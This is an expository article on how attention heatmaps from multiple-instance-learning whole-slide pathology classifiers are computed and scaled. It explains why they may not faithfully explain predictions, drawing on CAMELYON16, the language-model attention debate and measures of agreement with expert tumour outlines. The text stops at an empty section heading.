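# Attention heatmaps from whole-slide image classifiers as explanations for pathologists, and the tumour tissue they miss

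## How a slide classifier produces an attention heatmap

An attention heatmap is a coloured layer over a digital image of a tissue slide. Its colours show how much weight a computer program gave each small area of tissue when it classified the slide, for example as containing cancer or not. Developers of such classifiers commonly show the map to pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, to explain the program's answer. On this reading, the red tissue mattered and the blue tissue did not. Whether that is right depends on whether the red tissue is what an expert would outline, whether the program's answer relies on it, and whether pathologists judge better when they see the map. All three depend on how the colours are produced, which involves a few formulas and some choices about display.

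### From glass slide to patch vectors

A laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue, stains it (usually with haematoxylin and eosin, or H&E, which colour it purple and pink) and mounts it on glass. A scanner then photographs the whole slide at microscope resolution to produce a whole-slide image. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) report in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* that one such image contains around 10 gigapixels, with each pixel about 0.25 micrometres across. An ordinary image classifier can't process an image that large all at once.

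The standard way around this is to cut the slide into small squares called patches (also called "tiles" or "instances"). CLAM, an open-source pipeline released with *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), first makes a mask of the tissue. It shrinks the image, measures colour saturation at each point, keeps the saturated areas as tissue, fills small holes and discards specks. It then cuts the area inside the mask into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, edge to edge. In the CLAM study, lung biopsies averaged 820 patches each at 20× magnification, and the public lymph-node slides averaged 41,802 each at 40×.

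Next, a patch encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Lu and colleagues used ResNet-50, a network trained on a collection of everyday photographs called ImageNet. It reduces the 196,608 colour values of a patch to 1,024 numbers. The classifier then works only with these vectors, which is why it can train on thousands of slides within hours on a workstation. It also means that each attention weight applies to a whole patch, so a pathologist can't tell from the weight which cells in the patch mattered.

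The usual choice of encoder today is a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on huge collections of tissue images, mostly without diagnostic labels. In *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, Ling, Lei and colleagues (2024) combined two encoders trained on natural images and four trained on pathology images with a dozen slide classifiers, and the pathology encoders gave markedly better results on lymph nodes. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, a benchmark from March 2026, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues chose UNI2 and Virchow2, two recent models that had done well in earlier comparisons of accuracy and robustness. Developers often freeze the encoder and train only the parts after it on their slides.

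### One label for thousands of patches

Those later parts learn from a single label per slide. Pathologists record a diagnosis for the slide or even for the patient, and marking tissue pixel by pixel would be costly and exhausting (Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues, 2024, *Multiple Instance Learning for WSI*). In *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017), one expert needed about 30 hours to mark every metastasis on 129 lymph-node slides. Eleven pathologists who only had to judge whether each of the same slides contained a metastasis took a median of two hours.

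Learning from such labels goes by the name of multiple instance learning (MIL). The slide is a "bag" with a known label $Y$, and its $K$ patches are "instances" whose own labels $y_1, \dots, y_K$ exist but remain unknown. The classical assumption ties the two together:

$$Y = \max_k \, y_k$$

A slide is positive if at least one patch contains tumour, and negative if none does. This assumption holds for finding cancer, but it makes less sense for other things researchers predict from slides, such as the activity of a gene or how long a patient will survive, where no single patch can be given the label. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore drop the assumption and allow any hidden relation between the patches and the slide's label. On those tasks, a red patch can't be read as a positive patch, because individual patches may not be positive or negative at all.

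The formula suggests a classifier that scores every patch for tumour and uses the highest score for the slide. Only one patch per slide then supplies a training signal, which Lu and colleagues give as one reason this method needs so many slides. Averaging all the patch vectors uses every patch but dilutes small tumours. At 40× a patch is about 0.06 mm wide, so a round tumour deposit 0.2 mm across fills roughly eight patches, which contribute 0.02% of the average on a lymph-node slide of average size. Attention is a compromise between the two methods that takes a weighted average of the patch vectors, using weights the network learns.

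### The attention formulas

The version in general use comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. Let $h_k$ be the vector of patch $k$. A small network first computes a raw score for each patch:

$$e_k = w^\top \left( \tanh(V h_k) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(U h_k) \right)$$

Here $V$ and $U$ are matrices and $w$ is a vector, all made up of learned numbers. The function $\tanh$ maps its input to the range from −1 to 1, $\mathrm{sigm}$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A simpler version omits the second factor, the "gate". Ilse and colleagues added the gate because $\tanh$ is close to a straight line over much of its range, which could limit the patterns the score can capture.

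A softmax then turns the raw scores into attention weights:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(e_j)}$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of a slide sum to 1. The reason for this second property is practical: a slide with 50,000 patches and a biopsy with 800 should give averages on the same scale. The average itself is the slide vector,

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k,$$

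and a classifier turns $z$ into the probability that the slide is positive.

The mechanism works well on a toy task in the same paper. Each bag was a set of handwritten digits, labelled positive if it held at least one 9, and the network was trained only on these bag labels. In an example with thirteen digits, the trained network classified the bag correctly, and the high weights were on the nines.

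Still, the training procedure does not require positive patches to receive high attention weights. It adjusts $w$, $V$, $U$ and the classifier together to get the slide labels right, and any set of weights that does so is acceptable. Ilse and colleagues wrote that positive patches should "ideally" have high weights, and called attention a "proxy" for patch-level scores, which their network does not compute.

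How indirect the proxy is becomes visible when the classifier is a single linear layer, as in CLAM. With $c$ for the classifier's own weights and its constant term left aside, the score of the slide for a class is

$$c^\top z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \, (c^\top h_k).$$

Each patch thus contributes the product of its attention weight and a second factor, which can be positive, negative or close to zero. The second factor determines whether the patch counts for the class, against it or hardly at all. An attention heatmap shows only the attention weight.

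Small differences in implementation also change the heatmap. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, pass the raw score through a sigmoid before the softmax. A sigmoid returns values between 0 and 1, so no patch in their model can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of any other. The original form has no such fixed limit. Afonso and colleagues noticed that replacing the $\tanh$ with LeakyReLU, another common function, concentrated attention on fewer patches.

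### What "attention" refers to in other classifiers

CLAM uses the formulas above but computes a separate set of weights for each class, so a model for three kinds of kidney cancer has three attention branches and three slide vectors. The heatmap shows the weights from the predicted class's branch. CLAM also adds a second training task. On each slide, it takes the eight patches with the highest weights for the true class and the eight with the lowest, provisionally labels them as evidence for and against that class, and trains an extra layer to tell them apart. Lu and colleagues expected some of these labels to be wrong, so they chose a loss function that tolerates such errors.

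Transformer-based models, of which TransMIL is the best known, combine information across patches before pooling. Each layer computes attention weights for how strongly every patch draws on every other patch, and mixes their vectors accordingly. Because these weights apply to pairs of patches in each layer, whoever draws a heatmap must choose a rule for condensing them into one number per patch. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use attention aggregated in this way for their transformer heatmaps.

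Mamba-based models also let patches interact, but they treat the patches as a long sequence, and the computation grows only in proportion to its length. MambaMIL ends with ordinary attention pooling, so its map shows raw weights, as in the 2018 design. Unlike in that design, however, each patch's vector already carries information from elsewhere on the slide before it is weighted, so the evidence may not be in the highlighted patch.

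So the same red spot can represent any of three different quantities. The simplest comes from the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, which was still among the most widely used methods when Hashimoto and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2026.

### From weights to colours

If attention were spread evenly over an average lymph-node slide, each patch would have a weight of about 0.00002. A colour scale running from 0 to 1 would paint the whole slide in one shade, so the software has to stretch the values first. Ilse and colleagues used min-max scaling:

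$$a'_k = \frac{a_k - \min(a)}{\max(a) - \min(a)}$$

Lu and colleagues instead rank the slide's patches by raw score and convert the ranks to percentiles. They then colour the highest percentiles red and the lowest blue in a half-transparent layer over the tissue.

An invented example with four patches per slide shows which information these steps keep and discard. Slide A contains tumour in patch 1. Slide B has no tumour, and each of its raw scores is 3 lower than the score for the corresponding patch in slide A.

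| Patch | Raw score, slide A | Raw score, slide B | Attention weight, A and B | Min-max value | Percentile value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two slides get identical weights. Subtracting the same amount from every raw score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Because the weights must sum to 1 on every slide, they only show how patches compare with others on the same slide, so a slide without tumour still has hot regions. The classifier can still tell A from B because their patch vectors differ, as do the averages of those vectors, but the heatmap doesn't show this difference.

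If CLAM predicts "normal", its heatmap comes from the branch for "normal", and red marks tissue that weighed heavily towards that prediction. A pathologist who has learned to read red as tumour would mistake that tissue for tumour. More generally, Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a high attention score is not evidence that a patch differs from normal tissue, and they propose a separate significance test for such a difference.

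The last two columns of the table show how much the choice of scale matters. Min-max scaling preserves the skew of the weights, so patch 2 looks nearly as cold as patch 4, while percentile scaling gives patch 2 an intermediate colour. Percentile scaling also fixes in advance how much of the slide will look hot. On a lymph-node slide of average size, the top tenth is always about 4,200 patches, so if the only tumour is a deposit of eight patches, most of the red area must be something else.

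The last step is to smooth the heatmap. Patches laid edge to edge give a blocky picture, so Lu and colleagues overlap them and average the scores where they overlap. They use an overlap of 25% for whole slides and 95% for close-ups and biopsies. At 95%, each patch is shifted about 13 pixels from the last, and some 400 patches contribute to the colour of each point. The resulting map is finely graded and often seems to trace the border of a tumour. However, the prediction used only the patches without overlap, and the extra ones were added only to draw the map. Lu and colleagues caution against reading the map as a precise outline of tumour, because the scores are relative.

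### CAMELYON16

To check whether hot regions coincide with tumour, researchers need slides on which experts have outlined all the tumour. Most tests use slides from CAMELYON16, a dataset that Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues assembled for a competition in 2016. It has 399 slides from 399 women treated for breast cancer at two Dutch hospitals. Each slide shows a sentinel lymph node, the node that cancer cells leaving the breast are likely to reach first. The organisers split the slides into 270 for training and 129 for testing. Of the test slides, 49 contain metastases.

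Pathologists sort these metastases by size. A macrometastasis is more than 2 mm across, and a micrometastasis is between 0.2 and 2 mm. Anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells, which may be single cells or tiny clusters. Litjens and colleagues report that the largest deposit is a macrometastasis in 82 of the 399 slides and a micrometastasis in 77. The organisers left out slides with only isolated tumour cells because the clinical importance of these cells is disputed.

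The outlines are unusually reliable. Two annotators drew them, and one of two breast pathologists checked each slide. For difficult cases, and for all slides that looked free of tumour, they also consulted a neighbouring section, where an antibody stain for the protein cytokeratin makes any tumour cells stand out. H&E alone is hard to read at this scale. The expert who spent 30 hours on the test slides without the antibody stain missed 27.6% of the individual metastases.

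The task also suits the question because it satisfies the classical MIL assumption exactly. A slide is positive if and only if at least one patch contains metastasis, so attention should find positive patches here if it finds them anywhere. The deposits range from a handful of patches to a large part of the node, so the dataset tests a heatmap on both easy and hard cases. The dataset is also free, and researchers still use it because they can readily compare their results with older ones. *ConMIL*, a slide classifier from September 2026, reports results on the official split of 270 training and 129 test slides.

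It has weaknesses that affect how heatmaps are judged. The organisers deliberately included far more metastases than pathologists see in routine work. Some slides carry two consecutive sections of the same node with outlines on only one of them, and Litjens and colleagues list 15 slides that may contain unmarked tumour. A heatmap that highlights this unmarked tumour is correct, but a comparison with the outlines will count it as an error. Ling and colleagues later had pathologists review the whole collection again. They removed slides that were blurred, badly stained, ambiguous or showed signs of earlier treatment, corrected the labels and outlines, and kept 386 of the 399 slides. Eight of the remaining slides contained only isolated tumour cells, which the original design was meant to exclude.

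## What it would mean for a heatmap to explain a prediction

People want different things from an explanation, and an attention heatmap can provide one of them without the others. The heatmap consists of numbers that the classifier computed while making its prediction, so it is easy to treat the map as an account of that prediction.

*Agreement* is how well the highlighted patches match the tissue an expert has outlined. A researcher can compute it from the map and the outlines without running the classifier again. *Faithfulness* is how well the map reflects what changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not an expert would approve. Testing it requires changing the input and seeing how the output changes. *Usefulness* is whether pathologists judge better with the map than without it, and testing that requires an experiment with pathologists.

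Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a similar distinction for language models between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Agreement with an expert's outlines is a measurable form of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

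### Each sense without the others

Suppose a laboratory's staff used to mark cancerous slides in pen, and a classifier trained on those slides learned to respond to ink. The tumour patches could still have a combined attention weight of 0.9 while adding nothing to the score, and one inked patch could have a weight of 0.1 and count heavily for cancer. The map would then highlight the tumour even though the prediction depended on the ink. It would agree with the annotations without being faithful, and if the tumour were a macrometastasis that any pathologist would notice unaided, it wouldn't be useful either. Real classifiers can also rely on tissue outside the tumour. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo (2024) found that their most accurate lymph-node classifier still called about a quarter of metastatic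 slides positive after they had removed every patch containing tumour.

A map that highlighted the ink would be faithful, but it would match no outline and wouldn't help a pathologist diagnose the slide. It would be useful to the developer, so usefulness depends on who is reading the map and for what purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention weights correlate well with the importance of the input features, and tested whether showing people the attention increased their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention still could not serve as an explanation. This is only indirect evidence about usefulness in the sense meant here, because trust and reliance are not the same as better judgement.

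A heatmap can be useful without showing what led to a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine one that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model when it is right and do better at their task. Yet the highlighted words had no bearing on any prediction. The equivalent for slides would highlight random cellular tissue when the classifier is right and blank glass when it is wrong. Such a map works only as a confidence score, which could be given as a number.

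### Causal validity and causability

A review by the computational pathology group of MICCAI, a society for medical image computing, defines "causal validity" as whether the regions an explanation highlights influence the model's prediction (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*). Establishing it requires an intervention, such as covering a highlighted region and checking that the prediction changes. Causal validity means the same thing as faithfulness, but its definition also specifies the kind of test.

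Their other term, "causability", is the extent to which an explanation helps a pathologist form a useful and clinically meaningful understanding of what caused the output. They would assess it by having pathologists rate explanations and by comparing highlighted regions with expert outlines. Causability therefore covers agreement and part of usefulness. Agreement and usefulness are worth separating because a map can match the outlines perfectly without changing any diagnosis, and a pathologist may rate a map as meaningful and still make worse decisions with it.

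The review's example is a model that predicts survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. If the model relies on a pattern of dead tissue ringed by crowded tumour cells, and the map highlights that pattern, the explanation has both properties, because pathologists already know the pattern as a sign of poor outcome. If the model relies on slide edges or folds in the tissue, a map that accurately shows this has causal validity but no causability.

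Innani and colleagues are not quite consistent about attention in their review. They warn that attention weights need not reflect importance in a faithful or causal way and can't replace an explicit evaluation, but elsewhere they describe the weights as indicating "the relative contribution of each patch" to the prediction. It is easy to treat a patch's weight as its contribution without noticing, and the usual argument for attention heatmaps depends on doing so.

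### The usual argument

Spelled out, that case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The classifier gives some patches more weight than others.
2. Those patches are what it used to reach its answer.
3. Experts recognise those patches as tumour.
4. So the classifier reasons as a pathologist would.

*Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) presents attention heatmaps as showing the regions that "most influenced the final prediction", and suggests that they could help pathologists verify predictions and build trust. *SCALE* (2026) treats attention weights as a measure of each patch's relative contribution. For *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed the heatmaps and confirmed that they were consistent with tumour-relevant regions. The paper calls this qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation.

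The first premise is true of any classifier with attention pooling, since the weights are part of its formula. But the weights may not be stable. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues (2026) followed four attention-based slide classifiers through training on two public datasets. The distribution of attention kept oscillating from one pass through the data to the next and did not converge. A heatmap thus shows the weights as they were when the developer happened to stop training.

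The argument fails at its second premise, because training rewards only correct slide labels. *GCE-MIL* (2026) points out that this is a different goal from finding good evidence. A small example shows how far attention and evidence can diverge.

### A slide with three patches

A linear classifier like CLAM's scores a hypothetical slide with one patch each of fat, tumour and stroma (connective tissue). The second factor in the product from the previous section, $s_k = c^\top h_k$, is the evidence of patch $k$ for or against "tumour". The slide's score is $S = \sum_k a_k s_k$, and the classifier predicts "tumour" if $S$ is above zero.

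| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence | Contribution to score | Score without this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 3.00 |
| Tumour | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 | −0.86 |
| Stroma | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, so the classifier correctly predicts tumour. The heatmap is hottest over the fat, even though the fat lowers the score. Removing the fat rescales the other two weights to sum to 1, so they grow from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The score rises to 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.0. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, removing the patch with the most attention raises the predicted probability of tumour from 65% to 95%.

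The same algebra works for any slide. Removing patch $k$ changes the score by

$$S_{\text{without } k} - S = \frac{a_k}{1 - a_k}\,(S - s_k).$$

When a patch is removed, its attention weight affects only the size of the change in the slide's score. The direction depends on whether the patch's evidence is above or below the current score, and the heatmap does not show that evidence. Removing the stroma raises the score slightly, because the stroma contributes nothing but dilutes the contribution of the other patches.

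An attention weight therefore has no sign and refers to no class. Reversing the sign of every number in the classifier's vector $c$ reverses all the evidence. The score becomes −0.6 and the answer becomes "no tumour", but the heatmap stays the same. Separate attention branches for each class, as in CLAM, tie each weight to a class, but a patch with high attention in the tumour branch can still lower the tumour score.

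Ignoring cold patches is also unsafe, because a patch with a weight of 0.02 and evidence of +50 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and evidence of +2. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) makes the same point about non-linear networks, where patches with low attention can still contribute substantially.

*Additive MIL* avoids these problems because its design lets one compute each region's contribution exactly. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) explains that the model multiplies each patch's vector by its attention weight and passes the result through a patch classifier, which returns a positive or negative score for every class. The model builds the slide's prediction from these scores. The "contribution" column in the three-patch example already has this form because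 the classifier there is linear.

The numbers in this example are invented, and a trained network is unlikely to put 60% of its attention on fat. In many models, attention probably matches the evidence fairly well. The example shows only that the design doesn't guarantee this. *CAR-MIL* (2026) reports that when researchers remove patches from a standard trained attention model in order of attention, its confidence doesn't fall steadily, although it should if the order reflected importance. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that the highly attended patches may not be enough for the prediction, and that the remaining patches might have produced it too.

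### From the right tissue to the right reasoning

Comparing a heatmap with experts' tumour outlines can measure whether its hot patches fall on tissue they recognise as tumour. But even a perfect match wouldn't show that the heatmap is faithful to the classifier, because a pathologist who confirms that a red region is tumour has judged the tissue and not the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, arguing that people who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they exclude comparisons with labels that people have supplied, which on slides would include tumour outlines. A faithful heatmap of a wrong prediction ought to look wrong, and would therefore score poorly on a test based on agreement with experts.

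Even if the first three premises hold and the classifier does rely on tumour, the conclusion doesn't follow, because knowing where the classifier's evidence lies doesn't show how it uses that evidence. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heatmap is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They use "explanation" to mean a statement in ordinary language about what the model does, specific enough to predict its output on new images. Their example is a classifier trained on cows in meadows and camels in deserts. "It recognises meadows and deserts" is an explanation, because anyone can test it with a photograph of a cow on sand.

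Schirris and colleagues then tested such a statement on a slide model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer. Earlier analyses suggested that the model gives higher scores to disorganised tumour and to tumour invading fat, and lower scores to well-organised tissue and to tissue with immune cells. They slid a window across boundaries between tissue types and recorded the score for each patch. Tumour cells mingling with fat consistently raised the score, as predicted, but healthy glands also raised it, often to very high values. Immune cells raised it in one place and coincided with low scores in many others. A heatmap would have shown that the glands influenced the model's output, but not that this healthy tissue increased the estimated risk.

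In the same study, the researchers tried to measure how good such a statement is. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, a description of each of 132 patches together with an explanation, and had it predict whether the risk score was high or low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its predictions scored 0.55 with an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels. They scored 0.62 with the detailed explanation, and the same with a crude one in which tumour raises the risk score and immune cells lower it. On the 29 patches with the most extreme risk scores, the results were 0.79 with the detailed explanation and 0.77 with the crude one. This is a small test of one model, and it couldn't separate the detailed explanation from the crude one. Still, it checks a claim about reasoning, which comparing a heatmap with an outline does not.

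### The dispute over attention in language models

In 2019, language researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Their text classifiers used the same kind of attention to weight words, and many papers showed the weights by colouring the words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if the weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

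For the first test, they compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly, and with the effect of leaving each word out. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector also carries information from the words around it. On seven two-way classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means identical order. The correlation between attention and the effect of leaving words out was similarly weak.

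For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found them. In one negative film review, the model had attended to the word "waste", but its prediction stayed the same when most of the attention was on "was" instead. They concluded that one can't say the model made its prediction *because* it attended to "waste".

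Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They examined only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that go into the weighted average, not how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, as when the fat was removed above. Erasing the most attended item usually had more effect than erasing a random one, so attention carried some information. But in models that weighted whole sentences, erasing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of the test texts on every dataset. When they erased items one by one until the decision changed, ordering them by gradient often required far fewer erasures than ordering them by attention.

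Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to the second of Jain and Wallace's tests. They found the correlation results convincing. Their first objection was that attention weights can't be changed freely, because a trained component computes them from the input. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and made up new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. The second objection was that attention could offer one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

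They also ran fairer versions of the test, training whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. They found such models, but the attention differed less from the original's than the made-up weights had. The researchers then forced a simple network, which sees each word in isolation, to use a given set of weights. On film reviews it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The original weights had evidently captured something real about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the alternatives should make anyone looking for the one true account of a model's decision cautious.

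### What carries over to slides

Jain and Wallace suspected that the weak correlations came from the recurrent network, which mixes information between words before attention weights them. Basic attention pooling on slides has no such stage. The encoder handles each patch separately, so a weight on a patch's vector is a weight on that patch. The closest match in their experiments is a simple model without recurrence, where the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Serrano and Smith likewise found that without mixing, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace's concern still applies to TransMIL and MambaMIL, because their patches exchange information before pooling.

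The higher correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Jain and Wallace computed the gradients with attention held fixed. In the simple model, a word's gradient then contains its attention weight as a factor, so some of the correlation follows from the formula alone. They also used the absolute size of the gradient. On a slide, a patch that counts strongly against the answer would therefore rank as highly important, so even a correlation of 0.8 would not rule out a map that is hottest over the fat. Serrano and Smith's most efficient ranking often used the product of attention and gradient. In a linear slide classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to a patch's weight is the patch's evidence, so this product is the patch's contribution to the score.

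The argument from alternative weights also applies to slide classifiers. In the three-patch example, weights of 0 for fat, 0.15 for tumour and 0.85 for stroma also give a score of exactly 0.6, but the heatmap is hottest over the stroma. On a slide with 40,000 patches, countless weightings give the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies too, since nothing shows that a trained attention network would ever produce these weightings. The oscillation that Ye and colleagues observed is suggestive, but it concerns a model that is still changing, so it doesn't show that two finished classifiers with the same predictions have different maps.

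Two lessons from the dispute also apply to slides. Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether their models needed attention at all, by fixing all weights to be equal. On one set of news articles the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they dropped that dataset, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For slides, the corresponding check is to compare the classifier with a plain average of the patches. A deposit of eight patches almost vanishes in such an average, so attention can make a difference there. It may be unnecessary where the relevant pattern fills most of the slide. The second lesson concerns redundancy. Serrano and Smith explain the unchanged decisions partly by noting that several sentences can each carry enough signal. A macrometastasis covers a great many patches, so removing the hottest one is a poor test of whether the tumour mattered.

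Jain and Wallace also found an exception. When the task was to detect diabetes in hospital discharge notes, shuffling the attention on positive cases did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telltale words. A slide with a micrometastasis similarly has a few decisive patches among thousands of irrelevant ones. If the analogy holds, attention should be most trustworthy on positive slides with little tumour, provided the model classifies them correctly, and least trustworthy on negative slides. Innani and colleagues also consider high attention easier to interpret in positive predictions than in negative ones.

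*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) later changed the question by asking why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to the many methods designed to produce them. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) found that attention indicated importance much better when training made the vectors it weights more distinct from one another. *CAR-MIL* changed training in a different way and brought attention closer to the known evidence in synthetic data. Faithfulness therefore varies from one trained model to the next. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that using counterexamples to prove one method after another "not faithful" is unproductive.

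### Conditions for a faithful map

If attention is not the right quantity to draw, it helps to know what would be. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, start from the idea that every patch $k$ has an evidence score $\epsilon_k$, a number for its impact on the slide's label. They set three conditions:

- **Context sensitivity.** The score of a patch may depend on the other patches of the slide.
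- **Positive and negative evidence.** A score above zero means that the patch supports the label, a score below zero means that it counts against it, and zero means that it is irrelevant.
- **Ordering.** Among positive scores, a higher one means a stronger impact in favour. Among negative scores, a lower one means a stronger impact against.

The condition on context matters because a single patch of a benign high-grade adenoma can look just like a malignant adenocarcinoma, and only the larger structure tells them apart. The group itself says that attention takes context into account only within a given layer and can't distinguish positive from negative evidence. In the three-patch example, attention also gets the order wrong, ranking the fat above the tumour. The contributions of −0.6, +1.2 and 0 have the right signs and the right order.

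Attention heatmaps don't show whether a region counted for or against a prediction, and Hense and colleagues illustrate the problem with a slide of a head and neck tumour. The classifier wrongly predicted that the tumour did not carry human papillomavirus (HPV). A signed heatmap, made by tracing the output back through the network, showed evidence for the virus along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found a higher density of immune cells at the border, which is a known but unreliable indicator of HPV. The attention heatmap did not distinguish the two areas or explain the negative prediction.

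The conditions concern a patch's effect on the slide's label. When the task is finding metastases, the true patch labels (1 for tumour, 0 for everything else) already satisfy them, so an expert's outline of the tumour would count as a perfect set of evidence scores while revealing nothing about the classifier. To explain a model, one has to apply the conditions to the function it has learned, including any shortcuts, as Hense and colleagues do in their method.

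They also concede that "impact" is hard to quantify. In the three-patch example, if impact means contribution to the score, the tumour has twice the impact of the fat, 1.2 against 0.6. If it means the change in score when the patch is removed, the fat has the larger impact, 2.4 against about 1.5. Both definitions give the fat and the tumour the right signs, and each correctly answers a different question about the same classifier.

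## How well highlighted regions match pathologists' annotations

Agreement is the easiest of the three properties to test, because it requires only the heatmap and an expert's outline of the tumour. Each patch is labelled tumour or not tumour according to the outline, and a researcher compares these labels with the patches' scores on the heatmap. There are several measures of agreement, and a heatmap that scores very well on one can score poorly on another.

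### The measures on one example

Take an invented slide of 1,000 patches, 100 of which lie inside a pathologist's tumour outline. Sort the patches by attention. The hottest 20 are all tumour, the next 100 include 70 tumour patches, the next 280 include 10, and the coldest 600 include none. To measure overlap, someone has to choose a threshold above which a patch counts as highlighted. With $A$ for the highlighted patches and $B$ for the outlined ones, the usual measures are

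$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|},$$

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Three thresholds give these results:

| Highlighted patches | Tumour among them | Precision | Recall | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
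| Hottest 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Hottest 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

At the strictest threshold, the map highlights only tumour but misses four fifths of it. Lowering the threshold raises Dice from 0.33 to 0.82, and lowering it further reduces Dice to 0.40. The attention weights are the same in all three rows, so a Dice score is hard to interpret without its threshold. For a single map, Dice and IoU carry the same information, since IoU equals Dice divided by (2 − Dice), but IoU is lower whenever the overlap is partial.

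Some researchers report only the precision among the top-ranked patches (the first row of the table). A figure showing a model's highest-attention patches is an informal version of this. It can show highlighted tissue that isn't tumour, but it can't show tumour that the map failed to highlight.

Other measures use the whole ranking and need no threshold. The patch-level AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5. The AUC for the example slide is 0.97, partly because the slide has many normal patches that are easy to rank below tumour. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall and is a stricter measure. It is 0.75 for the example, computed from the steps in the table. Its chance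 level is the share of patches that are tumour, here 0.1, so values from slides with different amounts of tumour aren't directly comparable.

Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) has a similar problem. The outline has only two values, so a map that gives every patch a different score can't reach a correlation of 1, even if it ranks all the tumour patches highest. If a share $p$ of the patches is tumour, the highest possible correlation for such a map is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. That is 0.52 for the invented slide, whose map reaches 0.49. With 1% tumour, the maximum falls to 0.17, so a reader expecting a value near 1 could mistake a perfect map for a poor one.

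### Agreement judged by eye

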